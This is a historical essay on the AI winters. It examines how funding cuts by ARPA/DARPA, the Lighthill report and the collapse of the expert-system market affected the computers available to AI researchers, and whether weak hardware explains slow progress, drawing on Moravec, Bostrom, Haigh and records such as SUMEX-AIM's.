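# AI winters and computing power: how funding droughts affected the hardware available to researchers and the pace of AI progress

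## What were the AI winters, and how could they have slowed AI research?

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research, and interest in it, fall sharply. AI is the branch of computer science that tries to program computers to do tasks that people can do and computers so far cannot. In its first decades the field needed large, expensive computers and had few sponsors. The most important was ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (DARPA from the early 1970s). Some writers have therefore blamed the winters for the field's slow progress before about 2010. They argue that a shortage of money left researchers with machines too weak to achieve much. If they are right, the failures of those decades are poor evidence of what researchers can do with much faster machines.

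*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists the signs of an AI winter: research money dries up, companies shut down their pilot projects, articles appear on why the technology failed, and researchers replace "AI" in their proposals with terms like "machine intelligence" or "decision support". Most accounts describe two main winters.

| Years | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | A workshop at Dartmouth College launches AI as a field |
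| about 1974–1980 | First AI winter (one historian denies that it happened) |
| early and mid-1980s | Commercial and military boom |
| late 1980s to the mid-1990s or later | Second AI winter |
| 2012 | A breakthrough in computer vision opens the way to current AI systems |

When the second winter ended depends on what one measures. Senator puts the end in the mid-1990s, but historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a two-decade slump. It reports that mentions of AI in a large body of English text were still becoming rarer in 2010, and that no AI work won the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, between 1995 and 2010. Haigh's earlier column in the same magazine, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, rejects the first winter, arguing that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s.

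### Where the name came from

The term "AI winter" dates from a time when money for AI was plentiful. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, introduced a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. DARPA had begun its Strategic Computing Initiative the year before, promising Congress military applications, and Japan was running its Fifth Generation project, a government program to develop a new kind of computer.

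*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), a printed transcript, records the worst case that McDermott asked his audience to imagine. In this scenario, Strategic Computing collapses within five years because its autonomous vehicles do not work. The Fifth Generation project leads nowhere, every startup fails, the large companies lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people already called this the "AI Winter", a play on "nuclear winter", the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought that even a milder version of the scenario was unlikely.

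His panelists disagreed about whether disappointment would lead to cuts. Roger Schank of Yale expected trouble to start in big companies that had set up AI groups with barely trained staff. He predicted that the companies' presidents would lose patience and complain to the top of the Defense Department, and that research funding would suffer along with the products. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University saw no reason for customers with false hopes to walk away, since they might just as well become better informed. Ron Ohlander, speaking for DARPA, predicted a shake-out among companies but steady government funding. Haigh judges that Drew McDermott's scenario was coming true by the end of the decade. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for the AI software of the day proved unsustainable.

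### What researchers were building

Symbolic AI was the dominant approach until the 1990s. A symbolic program represents the world in symbols, such as words or logical statements, and manipulates them by explicit rules. Many such programs search for a plan by listing the available actions, then the actions that each of those would make possible, and so on until some sequence reaches the goal. The list grows very fast. With ten options at every step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans, and a machine a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. Researchers often avoided the problem by limiting their programs to very simple worlds. SHRDLU, a celebrated program that Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis, could answer questions in English only about a simulated table of coloured blocks.

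A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Rather than relying on hand-written rules, it learns through a training procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network gives good answers on example data. Frank Rosenblatt built early networks, called perceptrons, with US Navy money, but by the 1980s the main AI textbooks left the approach out or dismissed it in a couple of sentences. Training can require a lot of computing power. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, wrote that the usual training procedure worked well for networks of up to a few thousand units, but that training time tended to climb steeply as networks grew. The deep learning systems that revived AI in the 2010s are neural networks.

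Expert systems, a branch of symbolic AI, were the commercial product of the 1980s boom. To make one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed human specialists, wrote their know-how down as if-then rules, and loaded the rules into a general program that drew conclusions from them. The usual example of success was XCON, which configured orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's minicomputers. Its first release had 480 rules, and Digital claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But expert systems gave unreliable answers outside the narrow field of their rules and could not learn, so people had to keep the rules up to date. By 1989, according to Communications of the ACM, Digital employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Faster computers probably would not have removed the need for this maintenance.

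### How to measure computing power

MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or fetching a number from memory. Much of the discussion of AI's hardware uses this unit because Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, used it to compare a century of computers in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). The scale is crude. Anders Sandberg, commenting in the same exchange as Hanson (1998), *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that a machine's rating depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design. He expected such comparisons to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

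A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Researchers count FLOP to measure how much computing went into training a learning system. MIPS measures speed, while a FLOP count measures the total amount of work, much as litres per minute measure flow and litres measure volume. A computer that performs a million FLOP every second performs about 86 billion in a day.

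Price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar buys. Moravec charts it as MIPS per $1,000, so a $50,000 machine running at 1 MIPS scores 0.02.

A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* over *T* years. If price-performance doubles every two years, it doubles 15 times in 30 years, and the same money buys 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as much speed at the end as at the beginning. Shortening the doubling time to 18 months gives 20 doublings and raises the factor to slightly over a million. Moravec says computer capacity doubled every two years until 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s, which gives a factor of about 104,000 between 1960 and 1990. That agrees with his statement that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold in those years.

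People often call this growth Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of Intel, although his 1965 observation was about the density of circuits on a chip. Bostrom suggests using the name for computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, which is the more useful definition for a laboratory on a budget.

### The argument from missing hardware

Moravec and Bostrom both argued in 1998 that AI's poor record should not discourage anyone. One can set out their reasoning as a chain of three claims:

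1. Less money for AI meant less computing power for each researcher.
2. Less computing power meant slower progress.
3. The failures of the lean decades therefore do not count against later claims about what AI can do.

Each claim can be false while the others are true, so it is worth seeing what each of them needs.

The power of a researcher's machine is the money spent on it multiplied by price-performance, which doubles about every two years. A laboratory that can spend only half as much on each machine therefore has to wait about two years to afford the power it would otherwise have had. The amount per researcher can fall because sponsors withdraw or because more researchers share the same sum, but only the first is a winter in the ordinary sense. A moderate cut would not have stopped growth. If a laboratory's spending per machine halved over ten years, it would still end the decade with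 16 times its original power, since five doublings multiply price-performance by 32. Moravec makes a much stronger claim, that the power available to individual AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, a period he calls "the big freeze". He attributes this only partly to lack of money, and allows that habit and a lingering opinion that the early machines ought to have been powerful enough also played a part.

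Whether more computing power would have sped up progress depends on what was holding the work back. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, thought that existing computers were sufficient and that theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Hanson raised a related objection, which seems to me the most serious one. Many researchers had deliberately chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much their programs knew, and Moravec's examples of progress in step with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields those researchers had avoided. Hanson also asked whose computer was supposed to matter. If progress follows the power of the typical researcher's machine, a sponsor could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and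 buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in that extreme case, but maintained that computing power set the pace under the conditions of the time.

Bostrom estimates that human-like performance needs at least 10¹⁴ operations per second. AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had about 10⁶, a hundred million times fewer. He concludes that the attempt to build human-like AI could not have succeeded at that stage, and that its stagnation has little bearing on the prospects of researchers with adequate machines.

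This part of the argument does not depend on a winter. No increase in funding could have bought a machine a hundred million times faster; at a doubling every two years, the wait for one would be about 53 years. If Bostrom's estimate of the requirement is roughly right, human-level AI was out of reach in 1975 regardless of funding. He uses the shortage of money, quoting Moravec at length, only to explain why there was so little noticeable progress of any kind. Even if he is wrong about money, slow hardware could still explain the early failures to reach human-level AI.

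Even if the old machines were too weak, though, there may have been other obstacles. Bostrom accepts that software has to come from somewhere, and that the episode showed AI to be harder than some pioneers had thought. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another founder, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function in organizations. Weak hardware may explain why no such machines appeared, but it does not explain why an expert who knew the hardware of his day expected them. Failed forecasts like his can be good evidence about forecasters' judgment even when they are weak evidence about what is possible.

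Haigh's denial of the first winter mainly challenges the claim about funding. If he is right, funding did not collapse across the field in the 1970s, so a collapse cannot explain slow progress in that decade. Funding problems might still have slowed research at some laboratories. Communications of the ACM acknowledges that any slowdown in DARPA funding hit a few prominent laboratories hardest, and those laboratories could have lost computing power while the rest of the field grew.

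## How much money did AI research lose, and who lost it?

It is hard to establish exactly how much money AI research lost, because sponsors seldom gave AI its own budget. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, much of DARPA's AI money was part of larger programs. One of them was Project MAC at MIT, which mainly developed time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. It spent about $770,000 of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. Such specific figures are rare, but it is easier to find out who paid for AI research, when they changed their minds, and which laboratories depended on them.

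### One main sponsor

AI research began with very little funding. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, mainly to cover the academics' summer salaries and expenses. A year later MIT gave John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch, a machine for punching programs onto cards. In return, they agreed to help supervise six graduate students. IBM might have become a second large sponsor, since its researchers had attended the workshop and it later welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories. But the company became less interested, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

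The scale of the work changed in 1962, when ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, repeats a claim that the agency spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. Carnegie Mellon became a third major recipient, and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) opened its own AI center in 1966. ARPA funded such groups without formal competitive review and did not commit them to specific results. J. C. R. Licklider, the office's first director, had taught at MIT and later returned to its faculty.

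Much of this money bought hardware. The SAILDART (1972) archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory contains notes from December 1972 on why DARPA should continue its funding. According to these notes, proper research computers for AI appeared only when ARPA made them possible, and Stanford and MIT had suitable ones by 1967. The notes may exaggerate ARPA's role because they were written to defend a budget, but the National Research Council confirms that a larger allocation in 1965 allowed Stanford to upgrade its computing. There were few other sources of funding. The National Science Foundation, the main civilian agency, made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s, although it helped pay for computing facilities.

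The amounts were small by military standards. Haigh calls the founders of AI "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a few buckets of money from a flood of Cold War spending. A policy change that barely affected the Pentagon's budget could therefore take away most of a laboratory's income, and AI did not yet have products that could attract another sponsor.

### The American cuts of the 1960s and 1970s

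The first large cut was to machine translation, which military sponsors had supported from early on. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel set up by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning report on the field's progress, and American sponsors stopped funding the research. This did not begin a general AI winter. The main AI laboratories were expanding at the time, ARPA had raised Stanford's allocation only the year before, and historians usually describe the mid-1960s as a golden age for AI.

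ARPA began cutting AI funding around 1970. Technology's Stories attributes the cuts to disappointment, because the pioneers had promised machines that would think, learn and create, and none had appeared. Moravec, recalling the early 1970s, also said the habit of making promises played a part. Haigh puts more weight on politics. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried that the military was gaining too much power over university research, and it barred ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs.

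This law is known as the Mansfield amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield. Haigh dates it to 1973, which is probably too late. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, an online history, identifies it as section 203 of Public Law 91-121. The 91 refers to the 91st Congress, which sat from January 1969 to January 1971. If that is the right law, Congress acted at least two years before the British report often blamed for the first winter was published.

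SRI's robot project was the clearest American example of lost funding. The program was built around Shakey, a mobile robot, and produced lasting work on planning and machine vision. When ARPA's expectations changed, the program was heavily criticized despite this work. The robot lost its funding, and Peter Hart, one of the researchers, moved into expert systems. DARPA also let its contracts for speech understanding research expire in the 1970s.

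But DARPA kept funding AI, and the National Research Council describes it as the source of most American support for the field from the 1960s through the 1990s. At first it paid for fundamental research at a few centers, and for the first 10 to 15 years researchers such as McCarthy, Minsky and Allen Newell could work with almost no concern for immediate applications. Later it spread its support more widely and tied it to military uses, while the National Science Foundation increasingly took over responsibility for basic research.

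Researchers who had to work on military applications lost some freedom, but a contract for applied work can pay for a computer as well as a grant for basic research can. If DARPA divided a similar total among more recipients, however, the old centers would have received less. Without yearly figures for each laboratory, nobody can measure either effect. The evidence indicates that funding tightened for some projects at the leading laboratories, but not that DARPA, the main sponsor, abandoned the field.

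### The Lighthill report and British AI

British AI research was similarly dependent on the Science Research Council (SRC), the main sponsor of university science. The most important AI center was at Edinburgh University, where Donald Michie started a small group in 1963. He later persuaded Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, both from Cambridge, to join him in a new department. Michie wanted to find out how to design intelligent robots, while the other two hoped that computer models would explain how the mind works. They soon fell out. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, and the university reorganized the department into a school under a steering committee, but this did little to calm the remaining senior staff.

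The SRC then asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field. Accounts of the council's motive differ. Jim Howe, who had taken over Gregory's group and later headed the AI department, knew the dispute at first hand. His *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) presents the review as the council's reaction to the quarrels. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions concerns about cost. McCarthy wrote in a review of Lighthill's report (SAILDART, 1974) that the council wanted help deciding on requests for support. Haigh makes the strongest claim, that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing its money from Michie's laboratory.

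Archival work supports part of Haigh's claim. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, showed that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer on his apparently independent report. This falls short of agreeing the verdict in advance, and Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill might have reached much the same conclusions without prompting. But he clearly had Michie in mind. In a 1982 letter, he claimed that his report had let Edinburgh continue its main AI work while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

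The review was modest. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described it as the impression of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Agar found the bill, which was £491.40 for 39 days' work.

Lighthill divided AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, including practical work for factories. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was meant to join the other two in a general science of machine intelligence, mainly by building robots. He supported A and C, although he found disappointments there too, but he opposed funding B, which put much of Edinburgh's research at risk. McCarthy thought these categories were so foreign to the field that most AI researchers who took them seriously would immediately be unable to follow Lighthill's argument.

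The report appeared early in 1973. Howe describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics that lasted about a decade. American researchers saw the danger, too. In May 1973 Nils Nilsson of SRI and ten colleagues from American institutions wrote to Brian Flowers, the head of the SRC, and Charles Rosen of SRI sent his own letter in June.

Edinburgh kept its AI research but reorganized it, as a university committee had recommended in 1974. The university replaced the school with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence, gave Michie a separate research unit, and lost Longuet-Higgins to Sussex. The new department had only four academic staff when its recovery began in 1983, very few for the country's leading center. That number doesn't show the size of the cut without a comparable count from before 1973, and some of the losses came from the quarrels rather than from the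 SRC.

Several things limited the damage. The department began to teach undergraduates, starting with a course on computational modelling in 1974/75, whereas its predecessors had taught only postgraduates. This probably made it more secure within the university. In a 1982 study of how AI became established, James Fleck observed that the field had made enemies in departments with heavy teaching loads through its publicity and its preference for research over teaching. Research also continued. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and Alan Bundy studied how programs could control their own search for solutions to mathematical problems. Lighthill's later claim that his report had helped Edinburgh's AI work to flourish is self-serving, but the department's output gives it some support.

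Lighthill's report is harder to connect with the cuts in the United States. It is usually said to have encouraged sponsors elsewhere to ask harder questions, but Haigh finds it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial British laboratory could have caused an international collapse. The order of events supports his doubt. ARPA had begun to cut around the start of the decade, the Mansfield amendment was probably law by then, and Stanford was preparing its defense in December 1972, before the report came out. Some Americans did know of the report in advance, since Lighthill had consulted McCarthy and Minsky, and Michie had drafted a reply by August 1972. The report did not start the American cuts, but it could have strengthened the case of sceptics there.

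### Haigh's case against the first winter

Haigh found that the field grew in the 1970s, even if money became scarce on both sides of the Atlantic. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group on AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership therefore grew about 23 percent a year during what were supposedly the worst years of the AI winter, compared with about 19 percent a year in the previous four years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

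Other signs point the same way. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common throughout the 1970s in Google's collection of English books and other texts. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977. Graduates of MIT or Stanford published seven AI textbooks between 1971 and 1977, and the ACM's 1978 model curriculum recommended an AI elective.

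However, headcount does not measure funding. The *SIGART Bulletin* distinguished a few highly visible sites with major efforts, many sites with small groups, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Someone in the last group could join SIGART and read its abstracts without a research grant. AI also had many more potential recruits, because computer science was attracting far more students. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in one year at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 in 1980–81.

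When a field grows quickly, funding per researcher can fall even if no sponsor cuts its spending. If total spending on AI had stayed level from 1973 to 1978 while the number of people sharing it grew as fast as SIGART's membership, spending per person would have fallen to about 35 percent of its starting level. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, that smaller sum would still have bought about twice as much computing power in 1978 as the original sum had in 1973. The real fall in spending per person was probably smaller, because many of the new members never drew on a research budget.

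SIGART's growth is also weak evidence of how the laboratories that mattered most for computing fared. A handful of institutions had received the large ARPA contracts and held most of the big machines used for AI. Haigh argues that their troubles distorted the historical record because people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their hard times came to be remembered as the whole field's.

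That explains well why the first winter is so prominent in insiders' histories, but it does not make the losses unimportant. The leading laboratories still dominated AI research in 1977. Six of the nine invited papers at that year's conference came from Minsky, McCarthy, Herbert Simon, two of Simon's former students, and a student of one of them. Cuts at such places could slow the most ambitious programs even while hundreds of people elsewhere were taking up the subject. Haigh's figures are strong evidence against a general winter in the 1970s, but they do not rule out a local one, which hit Edinburgh and some of the projects that depended on ARPA.

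### The boom of the 1980s and the second winter

Fear of Japan largely drove the next wave of funding. Japan's Fifth Generation project promised computers that would be easier to use, including through ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government invested massively in the technology. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. He also had a commercial interest, having cofounded three companies.

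In 1983 DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative and Britain launched the Alvey Programme, which paid for joint projects between companies and universities. Europe set up a research program called ESPRIT. Hart, who had by then cofounded an expert-system company, recalled new ones appearing about once a week.

British opinion of AI had begun to improve before Alvey started, as expert systems found practical uses. Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, coauthored an October 1982 report that recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Under Alvey, Edinburgh's department grew from 4 to 15 academic staff. The program also funded a five-year speech recognition project at a new center that the department shared with two others. An institute for applied AI opened at Edinburgh in 1983, broke even from the outset, and over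 its first ten years employed about twenty technical staff on a turnover of just under £1 million a year. Work from the lean years contributed to this boom, as Warren's Prolog strongly influenced the Fifth Generation project, which helped persuade Western governments to spend money on AI.

Cyc received the largest sum reported for a single AI project of the period. Doug Lenat wanted to give a program enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading, and estimated that entering the first body of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. According to Communications of the ACM, he obtained 400 researchers and more than $500 million from the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an industrial consortium that the US government backed in response to Japan. That would be about $250,000 per person-year, a high price for the 1980s, so the figure may include more than Cyc.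 The consortium began to collapse in 1994, and Cyc moved to a private company.

DARPA had promoted Strategic Computing to Congress with a version of the hardware argument. It assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language understanding and computer vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved, so it paid for work on microelectronics and multiprocessor supercomputers as well as AI. Speech recognition made good progress, but other projects disappointed, and budget cuts under President Reagan added to the pressure. After DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, its leaders quietly let the initiative fade and redirected computer research towards high-performance computing, especially numerical calculation. Ron Ohlander's forecast at the 1984 panel that government funding would hold steady through a commercial shake-out proved wrong within a few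 years.

DARPA was moving away from AI while continuing to invest in faster computers, so this episode fits poorly with the idea that a winter simply cuts off the supply of computing power. AI researchers may still have had trouble getting access to these machines, which DARPA now wanted mainly for other purposes.

The expert-system market failed for a different reason. Few companies could keep the staff needed for maintenance, since specialists were scarce and their wages had risen. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas, were prototyped in university and industrial laboratories, and reached the market through startups with university connections. Database companies such as Oracle thrived because every business could use their product. The comparison suggests that the AI companies lost customers because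 their software cost too much to keep running, and that they would have struggled even if investors had stayed patient. Makers of Lisp machines, costly computers built to run the main AI programming language, also depended on the expert-system boom.

Universities seem to have suffered less than companies in the second winter. Edinburgh won a share in a major new research center for human communication in 1989, and its computing departments received high marks for research in 1989 and 1992. When Haigh studied at Manchester in the early 1990s, it had four AI faculty members, along with postdoctoral researchers and funded doctoral students. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. These examples don't show total funding, and a university can keep its teaching posts while its research money declines. But they make it unlikely that AI research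 shrank everywhere as sharply as public discussion of AI, which by 2010 appeared in English texts less than a third as often as at its peak.

The main losses differed a good deal in who withdrew the money and who had been relying on it:

| Episode | Funder | Amount or scale, where given | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC report, 1966 | US military and other federal agencies | — | Machine translation researchers |
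| ARPA's turn to military needs, from about 1970 | ARPA / DARPA | Before the cuts, about $770,000 a year for AI within MIT's Project MAC | Leading laboratories, with a clear loss at SRI's robot project |
| End of the speech-understanding contracts, 1970s | DARPA | — | Speech research groups |
| Lighthill report, 1973 | Science Research Council | Edinburgh's AI department had 4 academic staff before Alvey and 15 under it | British AI, above all Michie's group at Edinburgh |
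| Wind-down of Strategic Computing, from late 1987 | DARPA | — | Autonomous vehicle and other military AI projects |
| Fall of the expert-system market, late 1980s | Corporate customers and private investors | — | Startups, corporate AI groups and Lisp machine makers |
| Collapse of the consortium behind Cyc, from 1994 | US companies, with government backing | More than $500 million reported for Cyc, possibly including other work | Cyc, which moved to a private company |

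## What computers did AI researchers use, and who paid for them?

Until the 1980s, most AI researchers shared computers with many other people, and government sponsors usually paid for the machines. A funding cut could leave a laboratory short of computing power only later, by delaying the next purchase, reducing the maintenance budget, or making researchers who had lost access to their own machine wait for time on someone else's. Judging how funding droughts affected computing power therefore requires knowing which machines sponsors kept buying as well as which projects they stopped.

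| Period | Machine | Speed, size or price, where known | Users | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | JOHNNIAC | Very small memory | Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and others at RAND | RAND, which worked for the US Air Force |
| 1960s and 1970s | PDP-6 and PDP-10 | About $1 million for a suitable machine in the mid-1970s | Whole laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon | Mainly ARPA |
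| 1974–1992 | SUMEX-AIM's PDP-10, later a DEC-20 | One processor at first, then two | Eventually about 20 projects across the United States | National Institutes of Health |
| By 1983 | DEC-10 at Edinburgh | — | AI researchers and others | British research council |
| 1980s | Lisp machines | — | One person at a time | At Stanford, the National Institutes of Health, DARPA and companies |
| About 1992 | Sparc-2 workstation | 20 MIPS | One person at a time | — |
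| About 1992 | Connection Machine CM-2 with 4,096 processors | About 40 MIPS on one robot program | A handful of AI laboratories | — |

### Time-sharing and small memories

Newell and Simon began working together at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit organization that supported the Air Force. RAND had JOHNNIAC, one of the first computers of modern design to run in the United States, and employed the programmer Clifford Shaw. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, credits Shaw with fitting Newell and Simon's theorem-proving program into the machine's tiny memory. Few people outside the defense world had access to such a computer. IBM sold its first commercial computer, the 701, almost entirely to government agencies and defense contractors, and federal officials managed the delivery schedule.

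Early computers generally ran one job at a time. Programmers punched their instructions onto cards, handed them in, and might wait hours for a result that showed only a typing error. In the 1960s the leading AI laboratories moved to time-sharing on the PDP-6 and its successor, the PDP-10, both made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. Users typed at terminals and got answers while they sat there. When Digital Equipment Australia offered a PDP-10 to the University of Queensland, it promised remote terminals and software compatible with the PDP-6. Compatibility let a laboratory replace its computer without rewriting years of programs.

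Interactive computing suited AI particularly well. *Edinburgh AI Dept* (Bundy, 1983) described the field's programming languages as tools for trying out ideas about how to mechanize a mental process. These languages often came with a text editor, so a researcher could quickly change a program and run it again.

Time-sharing was convenient, but it made programs run more slowly. A time-sharing computer works on one user's program for a fraction of a second, saves its place, and moves on to the next. If 20 programs are all calculating on a 1-MIPS machine, each gets at most 50,000 instructions per second, and somewhat less in practice because switching takes time. People who are typing or thinking use almost none of the processor's time, so 20 of them can write and test small programs without slowing one another much. But a program that needs hours of calculation has to compete with all of theirs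 for the processor.

How much a slower computer hurt depended on the research. A planning program that considers ten options at every step loses only slightly more than one step of look-ahead when it runs at a twentieth of the speed. But a robot that has to interpret a camera image before it can move may become too slow to be useful.

Memory could be just as scarce. Symbolic programs keep facts and half-finished plans in lists, and each item takes up extra space for the address of the next one. When users' programs did not all fit into main memory, the system had to swap them, copying one out to a disk or drum and loading another in its place. A laboratory could reduce the swapping by buying more memory, but the size of each program was still limited. An instruction on the PDP-10 had 18 bits for an address, so a program could refer directly to only 2¹⁸, or 262,144, words of memory (about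 1.2 million bytes). Users could wait for a slow program to finish, but a program that outgrew its memory had to be redesigned.

### Access to a computer as a barrier

Edward Shortliffe, a physician and computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in an annual report of about 1985 that machines that could support AI research had cost $1 million a decade earlier. That was more than MIT's Project MAC had spent on AI in a year. In his 1982 study, James Fleck argued that the cost of adequate computers kept other groups from competing with the few centers that had them. ARPA largely decided who could attempt ambitious AI research by choosing where to pay for machines.

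British researchers had worse computers, and Donald Michie lobbied for better ones after seeing what the Americans had. Max Clowes, who worked on computer vision, left for Australia partly because he could not get an adequate computer. Edinburgh did acquire a multi-access system, which let several people work interactively. Howe describes it as the second of its kind to open in the United Kingdom. It ran POP-2, a language for symbolic programming that Robin Popplestone and Rod Burstall had developed at the university. In 1969 Michie and Howe founded a small company to sell POP-2. The company failed to cover its development costs, but its systems supported work in British industry and universities for a decade or more.

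Edinburgh's researchers still did not have enough computing power for everyone, and the founders quarrelled over a new computer. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, reports that competition for equipment worsened a dispute over who should take over Richard Gregory's administrative work after he left. The university considered moving Christopher Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department.

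The cost of hardware probably also contributed to the Lighthill review. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centers, were asking for money to buy expensive American computers, and according to Bushell this was the cost that worried the SRC. In his reply to Lighthill, Michie argued for more funding so that Britain would have adequate machines.

In Britain, then, AI researchers needed expensive computers before they lost their funding, and that need helped put the funding at risk. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, counts reliance on large, expensive machines among the reasons AI as a whole was so vulnerable to changes of mind in government.

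### SUMEX-AIM, a new computer during the first winter

AI researchers in the United States gained a major new shared computer, SUMEX-AIM, during the supposed first winter. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, funded it as a national resource for AI research in medicine and biology. Since 1966, NIH had paid for a general-purpose computer service called ACME at Stanford University's medical school. That subsidy was due to end in June 1973, after which ACME would charge its users. Stanford applied to NIH for a new resource with different technical aims, which became SUMEX-AIM.

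NIH paid for SUMEX-AIM while DARPA was tightening its funding terms. The Mansfield amendment did not stop a health agency from buying a computer for AI. SUMEX-AIM's annual report for August 1974 to July 1975 names NIH's Biotechnology Resources Branch as the sponsor. NIH kept funding it until 1992, after both the first AI winter and the boom that followed had ended.

According to Computer History Wiki's *SUMEX-AIM*, the machine began in 1974 as a PDP-10 with one processor. It later gained a second, and a DEC-20, a newer model from the same manufacturer, eventually replaced it. The second processor let the computer serve more people at once, but it would not have doubled the speed of an ordinary program, which runs on only one processor at a time.

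Researchers elsewhere used the machine through telephone lines and early computer networks. Thomas Rindfleisch, who directed the resource for its whole life, recalls in *SUMEX-AIM Resource (1973 – 1992)* that it was the only one of the 63 nodes on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, that did not come under the Defense Department. He lists at least four projects that appear to have started in October 1973 and another ten that appear to have started between October 1974 and December 1978. Most of this growth therefore came during the years usually given for the first AI winter.

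Several of the best-known AI programs of the period ran on SUMEX-AIM. One was MYCIN, a Stanford expert system that used about 500 rules to identify the organisms causing an infection and recommend treatment. Jack Myers and Harry Pople, who had no suitable computer on site at the University of Pittsburgh, used SUMEX-AIM to develop INTERNIST, a program for diagnosing difficult cases in internal medicine. John Anderson started ACT, a model of human memory and learning, at the University of Michigan and continued it at Yale and then Carnegie Mellon. Shortliffe, who headed SUMEX-AIM from 1983, noted that Anderson never had to move the program or lose a day's work, because the computer stayed at Stanford.

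The arrangement also lowered the barrier that Fleck had described. Projects applied for time on the machine, which was free, and a committee that included Simon and Marvin Minsky reviewed them. Shortliffe called SUMEX-AIM "a great equalizer" because researchers with a good idea could get access wherever they worked. His report accompanied an application for more money, so he had reason to praise the system. But it did let a group in Pittsburgh do research that would otherwise have required its own million-dollar machine.

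SUMEX-AIM could not make up for every cut elsewhere. It served only medicine and biology, so it was of no use to SRI's robot researchers when they lost their funding. It provided computing but not salaries, which each project had to fund separately. Its capacity was also limited. One project, GENET, which offered programs for analyzing DNA sequences, attracted more than 300 molecular biologists within about a year. They overloaded the machine, and NIH set up a separate service for them.

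By about 1985, SUMEX-AIM had supported more than 36 biomedical projects. Nine projects were running on their own facilities, and the managers encouraged others to leave so that new ones could start. This is strong evidence that access to computing spread during the 1970s and early 1980s, but weaker evidence that any one program got much more computing.

### British machines after the Lighthill report

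British AI researchers also shared a publicly funded machine. The council that had commissioned Lighthill's report later became the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC). In September 1983, Bundy wrote that a SERC DEC-10 (another name for a PDP-10 system) met most of the computing needs of Edinburgh's AI researchers. The machine was in the university's regional computing center.

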